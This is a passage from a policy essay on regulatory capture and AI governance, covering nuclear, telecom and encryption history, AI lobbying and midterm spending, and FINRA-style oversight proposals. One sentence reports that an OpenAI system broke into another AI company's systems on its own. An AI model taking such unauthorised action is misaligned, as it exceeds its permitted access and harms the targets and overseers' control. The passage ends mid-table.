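Regulatory capture explains only part of this history. The industry asked for the liability cap and wanted to keep the accident study quiet, but in the 1950s the government had to coax power companies into building reactors. Officials neglected safety questions mainly because they wanted the technology to succeed quickly. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's hope that a government project would take safety more seriously than competing companies do. Officials trying to win a race have the same reason as a company to treat an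 unanswered safety question as a delay. Aschenbrenner conceded that he was not confident of the government's competence, but the commission's failings had more to do with its aims than its competence.

By 1974 both critics of nuclear power and President Nixon wanted to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. The critics no longer trusted it, and Nixon hoped after the Arab oil embargo that a separate agency would license plants faster. The law that divided the commission dates from 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate energy agency took over research and development. Some of that separation is now in doubt, because executive orders of May 2025 gave the Energy and Defense departments larger roles in approving civilian reactors. Critics complained that this defies what Congress intended (E&E News, *Officials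 defend expanded roles for DOE, Pentagon in licensing reactors*). The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* objects that the regulator must also consult both departments about radiation limits, even though both have an incentive to speed up the adoption of AI.

### AT&T and its friends in the Defense Department

In January 1949 the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, to make it give up its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. A few months later President Truman asked AT&T to manage Sandia, the laboratory that engineered nuclear weapons. The company agreed, and its president pointed out that the lawsuit would break up the organization whose help the government wanted.

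The Defense Department sided with AT&T and asked for the case to be postponed during the Korean War. In July 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to the attorney general urging him to settle, arguing that losing Western Electric would harm military work. House investigators later found that AT&T had drafted much of Wilson's letter. Under the settlement of January 1956, AT&T kept Western Electric. In return it had to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, mostly without charge, and stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications and government work.

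Security officials did override ordinary regulation here, but to protect the company from the rest of the government. They may not have decided the outcome, because the Eisenhower administration had inherited the case and showed little interest in pursuing it. In 1981, for much the same reason, another defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, asked the Justice Department to drop a later suit against AT&T. The department refused, and in January 1982 the company agreed to give up its local telephone businesses.

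### The defeat of encryption controls

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it had almost no commercial use, and the American government controlled it easily. Then academics with public funding invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without sharing a secret key beforehand. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop the funding. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers also received a warning that a cryptography conference would break arms export rules. After bad publicity and congressional hearings, the agency began to negotiate openly with universities in 1979, and for a while they agreed on a limited review of research.

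The agreement broke down as the internet grew. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and refused to let companies sell it abroad unless they weakened it or gave officials a way to get the keys. But banks, hospitals and online shops now needed it, and American software companies complained that foreign rivals were taking their customers. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while two government agencies held the keys. Civil-liberties groups campaigned against it, and few people outside the government bought it.

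The controls were also hard to enforce, because encryption software is only text. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that the Constitution protects source code as speech, and a report from the National Academies concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The government lifted most of the export controls in January 2000.

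Vermeer judges that the export controls very likely slowed the spread of strong encryption, but that the determined users who most worried the security agencies could still get it. The controls also weakened Americans' own security, because engineers had built deliberately weak "export-grade" settings into common standards. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still exploit those settings.

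### Why the outcomes differed

| | Atomic energy, 1946 | AT&T, 1956 | Encryption, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Uranium and the plants to process it | Factories and lines, which the company owned | None |
| Civilian market | None yet | Most American telephone users | Large and growing fast |
| Main customer | The government | The public, with the military also dependent on the company | Businesses and the public |
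| Result | State monopoly | Protection from the antitrust suit | Collapse of most controls |

The government can control a technology that depends on a scarce physical input, because inspectors can guard a uranium plant but not an idea that fits on a printed page. But it does not always use that control. In 1954 Congress let companies build reactors because it now wanted a civilian industry, even though uranium was no easier to obtain without the state than it had been in 1946.

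The size of the civilian market affects how strongly people resist national security controls. Few Americans outside the laboratories lost anything when the government kept control of reactors in 1946. By the mid-1990s, encryption controls were costing software companies sales and putting bank customers at risk, so the National Security Agency faced an alliance of opponents that could not have formed twenty years earlier. The mathematics was as hard to restrict in 1979 as in 1999, which suggests that the new customers mattered as well as the ease of copying.

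Who the customer is helps explain which side security officials take. The Defense Department depended on AT&T for weapons work and defended it. The National Security Agency wanted encryption companies to sell the public a weaker product, so it fought them. The three cases differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most, and a war could matter more than any of these factors.

AI combines features of all three. Anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it as easily as encryption software, but training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which a government can count and withhold. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich discusses a common objection to the nuclear comparison, that states held most of the dangerous technology in the 1950s, whereas industry drives AI. The American government would have to take a working business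 away from its owners and customers to repeat the monopoly of 1946, which it did not have to do with atomic energy. AT&T's arrangement would be much easier to repeat. A developer could sell mainly to the public, make itself useful to the military, and then ask the Defense Department for help when another part of the government tried to restrain it.

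## Whether AI companies get the laws they ask for

If regulation tends to protect the largest companies, we would expect frontier developers to ask for rules and usually get them. We would expect them to oppose strict bills and usually win if industries tend to keep rules weak. AI companies have taken positions on enough legislation since 2024 to test both predictions, but the results are hard to interpret because the companies have disagreed with each other about nearly all of that legislation.

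### What the companies asked for

The last row of the table covers the investors behind Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

| | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Preemption of state laws | Federal oversight |
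|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept federal or EU commitments as compliance | Supported the final, reduced version | Has sought it since March 2025 | Federal testing of frontier models |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then said benefits probably outweighed costs | Endorsed | Criticized early text, supported the final version | Opposed the 2025 moratorium; would accept it only with a strong federal law | Tests for catastrophic risk, licensed evaluators |
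| Google | Opposed | Did not endorse; its trade groups criticized the bill | Took no prominent position | Has sought it since March 2025 | An independent regulatory organization under government oversight |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step once signed | An alliance it co-founded opposed the bill | Favoured the 2025 moratorium, through lobbyists | Reportedly helped stop an executive order in May 2026, which it disputes |
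| Investors behind Leading the Future | Campaigned against it | Criticized it for regulating development | Spent millions against its co-author | Want one national rulebook | Want light regulation |

Most of the large developers fought SB 1047 and then accepted its milder successors. Anthropic could endorse SB 53 with little change to its practices, because it already published the kind of safety framework that the law requires. OpenAI praised the RAISE Act only after New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had negotiated a weaker text. This pattern seems to fit Peltzman's later view, that industries resist new regulation and then adapt to it, better than Carney's claim that big business created the rules. Advocacy groups, including the youth organization Encode, sponsored SB 53, but the law required what the leading companies already did, so they lost little when it passed.

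By June 2026 three of the developers were asking for more than that. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on 2 June, the same week Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI argued that the state laws were already heading in a similar direction, which should make it easier for Congress to build "a single national frontier safety regime" on them. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed transparency, audits and an independent body to set standards. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that transparency alone was no longer enough, and that Congress should not override state law unless it passed something at least as strong as the company's own proposal.

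Anthropic's proposal weakens the charge that the company wants regulation as a shield against liability. Erickson stressed that Amodei's September essay never mentioned product liability. But Anthropic (2026) had written in June that federal law should leave state common-law claims alone, which include many lawsuits over harm, and that obeying the federal rules should not give a developer immunity.

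Other companies and investors pushed for the opposite. In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order on government reviews of powerful new models, then shelved it. Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and David Sacks had persuaded the White House to call it off, while OpenAI supported the order. The Washington Post described last-minute calls from all three to Trump. The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that Musk and Meta denied this, saying that Trump spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg only after declining to sign. Sacks's objections are better documented. According to a Politico story summarized by Fortune (2026), he told Trump that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing regime in practice, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory.

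Less than two weeks after he shelved the order, Trump signed one that set up voluntary reviews. If the calls took place, they delayed an order briefly and perhaps changed some of its text. They would also show that treating the industry as a single group explains little here, since OpenAI lost to people who were supposedly on its side.

### The fight over preemption

Most of the industry has asked for federal preemption of state AI laws, and the outcome of this request is the easiest to check. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Lobbyists for Google and Meta supported the moratorium. Republican governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups opposed it, and a five-year compromise collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

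The White House took up the cause that autumn, and in November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Supporters tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. Such an order can deter states from legislating but can't repeal their laws, and California, New York and Illinois all went ahead. Jung, who works for a group that generally favours light regulation of technology, concludes that preemption will need votes from both parties.

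That need for votes has changed what the companies would have to accept in return. The White House wanted a light national framework, but Senator Marsha Blackburn, also a Republican, wrote a rival bill that would expose developers to far more duties and lawsuits, according to the law firm Steptoe. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page House draft that would displace state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, in exchange, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, much as California already requires, and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations.

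Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that this would turn a floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it as written. It preferred narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The draft does not fit well with the view that regulation protects incumbents. One of the state laws it would have displaced requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) explained that the draft would require such reporting only from frontier developers and exempt start-ups and open-source projects. The revised bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, bases its requirements on how much a company spends on AI research, which the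 Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte presented as a way to spare smaller firms. A later amendment could still help the leading companies, but the bill's sponsors were at least trying to avoid favoring them.

The FRONTIER Act also doesn't look much like the tobacco industry's bargain of 1965, when Congress blocked stricter state labels in return for a weak warning. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a July summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. A 30-day violation could therefore cost $30 million, while SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders against an imminent catastrophe. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the improvement but objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers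 to report violations.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a September Reuters report on it. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to appeal in federal court. The bill would override state laws. The senators had not yet published a text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should test the models.

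Neither measure had become law by early December. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new members take their seats in January will have to be reintroduced. The companies that wanted preemption have gone without it for almost two years, under a president who supported them. The developers that asked for binding federal oversight don't have it either. When Amodei, Altman and Musk called for more oversight in September, Trump dismissed the effort as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

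### Where the companies did better

The companies have done better at weakening state bills than at removing state laws. SB 1047 would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, build in a way to shut a model down, and pay for yearly audits. SB 53 has none of these requirements. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

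This is the strongest evidence in the AI record for corrosive capture, though there are innocent explanations for both changes. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders included Cuéllar, the legal scholar who had studied how agencies resist capture. The group's report favoured transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 followed much of it. New York may reasonably have wanted to match California so that developers would face one set of duties. The trend has also not been all in one direction, since Illinois brought back compulsory audits less than two years after Newsom's veto. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the state bills with European rules and companies' voluntary policies, describes a rough consensus, but also disputes over definitions and scope that can still stop a law.

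In Europe, companies got part of what they asked for. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. The Commission refused within days. But in November it proposed a delay, and high-risk uses such as hiring software now have 16 more months. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were running late, which gave the Commission a good reason to wait regardless of the lobbying. The American government was also pressing Europe to loosen its technology rules.

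The companies had also asked for a pause in the duties for general-purpose models, but those duties began on schedule in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to meet them, while Meta refused. The delay therefore helped companies that use AI in regulated settings more than it helped frontier developers. A theory in which the most powerful companies win would predict the reverse.

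### The midterm money

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which used a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Most of the money came from two opposed networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. The network started in August 2025 with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of the money went to elections.

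Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on this race, 42 percent of their total spending on primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

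Leading the Future can fairly claim to have beaten the candidate it targeted, and other legislators may have noticed. But its opponents outspent it by almost two to one, so the result can't show that the side with more money wins. The seat also went to someone whose views on AI are similar to his, so the $8.1 million achieved very little if the aim was to change the representative's views on regulation.

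After that primary, the networks became cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The next table lists races that White (2026) classed as competitive in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. It excludes the cryptocurrency industry's money. The South Carolina figure comes from Stan.

| Race | AI group's spending | Result for the group's side |
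|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
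| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Lost in November |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Won |

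The conservative group Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned voters about left-wing politicians who would regulate it. Public First did somewhat better than the others, but in very few races, and it spent its Nebraska and Alabama money on primaries months before the general election.

White's headline figures combine AI money with cryptocurrency money, so they don't show how AI money did on its own. Together, the two industries lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, and they had spent $74.7 million on the losing side. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent on a single Ohio Senate race.

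### Why win rates mislead

Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network and the model for the AI super PACs, claimed that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites. In competitive races they won 10 of 18, and about half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

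A super PAC can have a high win rate even if its money has no effect, because the rate measures how well it predicts elections. Suppose it backs 80 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and 20 who each have an even chance. About 88 of the 100 should win, even if its spending changes nothing.

The same caution applies to the losses. Democrats won both chambers in November, and all seven of the funded candidates in the table above who lost were Republicans. Some of them would have lost regardless of who, if anyone, funded them. To measure the effect of the money, a researcher would have to compare them with similar Republicans who received none.

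People in the industry disagree about how the elections went. Fairshake's supporters cited the 92 percent figure. Public First, which represents the part of the industry that wants safeguards, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, although the president of his company was one of the largest donors.

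Money spent on a candidate who is sure to win may buy access later, which election results would not show. That is a better defence of the safe-seat strategy than its win rate. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials took the meeting more than three times as often when the request revealed that the attendees were donors. A super PAC cannot legally give to a candidate directly, but a winner will know who paid for the advertisements.

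### Data centres, incidents and opinion

Voters felt strongly about AI in 2026, especially about data centres, which house the computers that train and run the models. Stan reports that they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election night. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping to decide several important races.

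Olson's theory helps explain why data centres moved voters when model safety mostly hadn't. Few citizens have much at stake in whether a distant laboratory tests its models properly. The neighbours of a proposed data centre are few, know each other, and expect noise and higher electricity bills, which gives them the reason and ability to organise that companies usually have. Their victories do not automatically lead to safety laws, though, because blocking a building does not create audit requirements, and the developer can build elsewhere.

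Polls had shown support for regulation well before the elections. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58 percent of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. That year Gallup found that 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety even if they slowed development. These results make preemption harder to defend politically, but they are weak evidence of how many people would change their vote over it, and for decades Congress has not passed many things that Americans told pollsters they wanted.

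Incidents seem to have affected officials more directly. The Jakarta Post linked the shelved order of May 2026 to fear of Anthropic's Mythos model. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation after an OpenAI system broke into another AI company's systems on its own. In a letter published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California, including Bores, called the behaviour of recent models "a warning shot" and asked the developers to agree on a slower pace without waiting for a law. These incidents have led to an order, an inquiry and a letter, but not to a federal statute. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press. Congress has not had one comparable to the steamboat and drug disasters, which killed people quickly and visibly.

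### What research on lobbying would lead one to expect

The largest study of who wins lobbying fights in Washington is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They drew lobbyists at random from federal disclosure records, giving busier ones a higher chance of selection, and asked each what issue they had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues, from the famous to the very obscure, whereas earlier research had often picked famous battles, which are unusual almost by definition. Baumgartner's team interviewed 315 lobbyists and officials, worked out who stood on each side, added up each side's resources, and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002.

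Policy did not change in four years on about 60 percent of the issues. The side that spent more on lobbying, or gave more in campaign contributions, won only about half the time. The side with more high-level government officials among its allies won nearly four times out of five.

Money may still influence policy despite these results. Groups often spend most on the fights they fear they will lose, which hides any effect the money has. Rich and poor groups also end up on the same side, as when drug companies and patients both want a drug approved. Baumgartner and colleagues stressed that existing policy already reflects earlier victories by the wealthy, who can now win by keeping it in place without spending much. A random sample of lobbied issues also leaves out those that companies kept off the agenda entirely.

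The advantage of the status quo explains the AI record well. There was no federal safety law in 2024, and there is none now, which suits the investors behind Leading the Future. But once California had passed SB 53, state laws became part of the status quo too, and the same investors found that getting Congress to preempt them was as hard as getting Congress to do anything else. Both results are unsurprising if most proposals fail. If industry power decides the outcome, we still need to explain why the companies won the first contest and lost the second. The importance of allies in government fits the record less well, since preemption had the president's support and still failed, partly because Republican governors and senators opposed him.

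AI companies may do better on questions that few voters follow. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually prevailed when the public wasn't following the issue, because politicians deferred to their expertise and left the details to informal working groups. Managers lost much of this advantage when an issue became prominent. If the same pattern holds for AI, companies should have more success with California's criteria for auditors than they had with a moratorium that every governor knew about.

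The early evidence on AI rulemaking is mixed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil-society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies bury regulators in studies, at least in public comments, but it can't show whom the agencies listened to. In earlier work that the paper reviews, Yackee and others found that businesses had a disproportionate influence on final rules. A later analysis of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, and that agencies often cited well-funded groups only to reject their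 comments.

### What would show that money changed a law

The RAISE Act is the best case to examine. The bill became much weaker between June and December 2025, and Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November, a month before Hochul signed. By Carpenter's standard, this timing is only preliminary evidence. An investigator would also need each dated draft and the messages between the governor's office and the companies. If the ban on releasing dangerous models disappeared the day after a company asked for its removal, and the new draft used the company's wording, that would be strong evidence of the company's influence. If Hochul's staff had already decided to copy California, the companies' requests would have made little difference. The investigator would also need to show that keeping the ban would have served the public better, which is debatable because the legislature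 never defined an "unreasonable" risk very precisely.

The next Congress will probably vote on preemption, which would offer a way to test whether election spending affects votes. If members who received AI money and won safe seats support preemption more often than members of the same party from similar districts who received none, the money may have mattered. Donors may also have chosen candidates who already agreed with them, so the comparison should account for what each member said about state AI laws before the first advertisement ran. The most persuasive evidence would be a group of members who opposed preemption, received AI money, and then changed their minds when no new bargain or incident could explain the change.

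## Whether a regulator can know enough without depending on the industry

A company that controls what its regulator knows can influence the rules without spending anything on elections. Frontier developers are well placed to do this because they employ most of the people who understand the newest models, and they own the training records, the internal test results and the models themselves. A regulator might fail to act on a danger because its officials never learn of it, or because they learn of it and keep quiet.

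### The price of a hidden finding

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole studied officials who keep quiet in a 1991 paper on regulatory capture. Their model has a legislature, an agency and a company. The company knows something the legislature doesn't, such as how cheaply it can produce, and profits from the legislature's ignorance. The agency sometimes finds proof. It can't forge evidence, but it can hide what it found and report nothing. The company will pay up to the full value of the secret to keep it hidden, so the legislature has to make reporting worth at least as much to the agency as the company's best offer:

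R ≥ V / (1 + c)

R is what the agency gains by reporting a finding, and V is what the company gains if the finding stays hidden. Cash bribes are illegal, so companies have to use less efficient favours, such as the prospect of a job. The money wasted on each dollar's worth of favour is c.

Suppose a government tester finds that a new model can break into bank networks, and that reporting it would delay the release and cost the developer $30 million. If the developer must spend $2 to give the tester a benefit worth $1, it could offer the tester up to $15 million for staying silent. No government pays its testers bonuses of that size. A ban on working for developers for some years after leaving might raise the developer's cost to $20 for each $1 of benefit, which would reduce the maximum offer to $1.5 million. If the law also let the developer avoid the delay by adding a safeguard costing $4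 million, the maximum would fall to $200,000. A second tester with an even chance of finding and reporting the same flaw would halve that again, because the developer's money would buy secrecy only half the time.

Laffont and Tirole concluded that legislatures should respond to the threat of capture mainly by reducing what companies have at stake, as the cheaper safeguard does here. But a developer that expects mild consequences from a bad test result has less reason to avoid one. Officials in the model are also more calculating than most real ones. A tester's professional pride is part of R and may be worth more than any bonus.

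### Officials who expect to change jobs

Critics of the revolving door usually suspect that companies reward lenient regulators with jobs later. In 2018, the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found evidence of this at the US patent office. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. Other inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests the patents were worse.

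Ed deHaan and three other accounting researchers found nearly the opposite in 2015. They followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, through 284 cases of misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined private firms had generally pursued their cases harder, apparently because winning showed how good they were. But the researchers also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

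The two findings are compatible, because the employers may have wanted different things. A developer that hires testers for their skill at breaking models would encourage tough testing, while one that hires them for their contacts would encourage them to go easy on developers. Governments also lose expertise if they refuse to hire anyone from the industry. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to run the federal AI testing centre because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor resigned after about three months.

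### Boeing's own inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration has never employed enough specialists to examine every part of an airliner, so for decades it let selected engineers at the manufacturers check designs on its behalf. The companies paid these engineers, but the agency appointed them and dealt with them directly. Rules adopted in 2005 let a manufacturer run its own unit of checkers and choose who served in it. Boeing's unit, approved in 2009, grew to about 1,500 people, and an agency office of roughly 45 people oversaw it.

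Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. In 2016 Boeing changed the software so that it could move the horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, although it relied on a single sensor. Boeing employees acting on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved much of the safety analysis, and some of the FAA officials who most needed to know about the change did not learn of it. At Boeing's request, the FAA left the software out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted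 him.

The agency had the legal power to demand any document about the aircraft, but its officials did not know which ones to demand. Congressional investigators also found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the company's checkers who answered reported undue pressure.

Delegation doesn't always end this way. From February 2009 to April 2018, no passenger died in a crash of an American airline, even though manufacturers were checking much of their own work. Congress expanded delegation in October 2018, weeks before the first MAX crash. But in 2020 it required the agency to approve each member of a company's unit and to review the assumptions behind critical new features before delegating work on them. An agency can safely let a company do much of the checking if the agency employs enough experts to notice when something important has changed.

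### Why nuclear operators obeyed their own inspectors

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. Its teams, which include engineers borrowed from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. Borrowing engineers helps INPO know enough to judge a plant, because someone who runs a reactor can tell when another operator is hiding a fault.

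The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could not fine anyone or shut a reactor. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why its members obeyed it anyway. They believed that another serious accident anywhere might close every plant, so each had a stake in how well the others ran theirs. Chief executives heard INPO's grades for their plants at a private meeting in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership and charged badly graded plants more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stood ready to act if INPO failed.

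That last threat may have mattered most. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant didn't improve enough. In March 1987 the commission shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left.

American reactors became more reliable during the 1980s, and emergency shutdowns fell sharply. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but the commission was also tightening its rules. INPO kept its grades confidential, which encouraged operators to be frank but prevented the public from checking whether the grades were fair. Operators could also tell each other about their mistakes with little commercial risk because they sold electricity in separate territories and hardly competed. AI developers compete for the same customers,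 so telling each other about flaws is riskier for them.

### Stockbrokers and the missing eighths

The most popular model for regulating AI is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organization that every American brokerage dealing with the public must join. It writes rules for more than 3,000 firms and can fine, suspend or expel them, subject to SEC review. Its $1.3 billion budget comes from industry fees and is almost as large as the SEC's, according to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026).

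FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it, a private version of the dual mandate. Nasdaq prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers almost never quoted odd eighths for 70 of the 100 heavily traded stocks they studied. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares lost at least $250 to the gap, compared with $125 if the gap had been one eighth. After newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the largest stocks began quoting odd eighths almost at once.

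In August 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to enforce its own rules and for giving the dealers too much influence. The association agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board. It also separated its regulatory arm from the market.

Christie and Schultz could discover the problem without the association's permission or a dealer's help because the price records were available to researchers. Outsiders have no comparable records for AI. They can query a released model, but they cannot see how the company tested it or which results it did not publish.

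FINRA has been more independent since then, though Kahn lists continuing complaints. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than complying. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, although the consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but it is still hard to defend labelling no firms at all.

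### The plans for an AI version

Mark Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, proposed an AI self-regulatory organization in April 2026. Congress would create a supervising agency, make membership compulsory and recognize the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, as the rule-writing body. Google proposed a similar structure in June and called it a "FARO". On 14 July Demis Hassabis published his own plan in an essay and wanted it operating by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Altman and Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who usually opposes anything like a licence, preferred it to direct government regulation.

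Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal carried the story as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which describes the plan as an attempt to please both banks and AI developers. Banks wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, and developers wanted predictable rules after the government abruptly restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

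Thomas revised the design at the end of July. His first version gave every member company a board seat. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) instead has the companies elect a smaller group of representatives, so that no company can easily push rules that suit only itself. He also replaced fees from developers with a charge on companies that provide computing power.

| | Thomas, July version | Hassabis | Treasury-backed draft |
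|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Charge on providers of computing power | Frontier developers | Undecided when reported |
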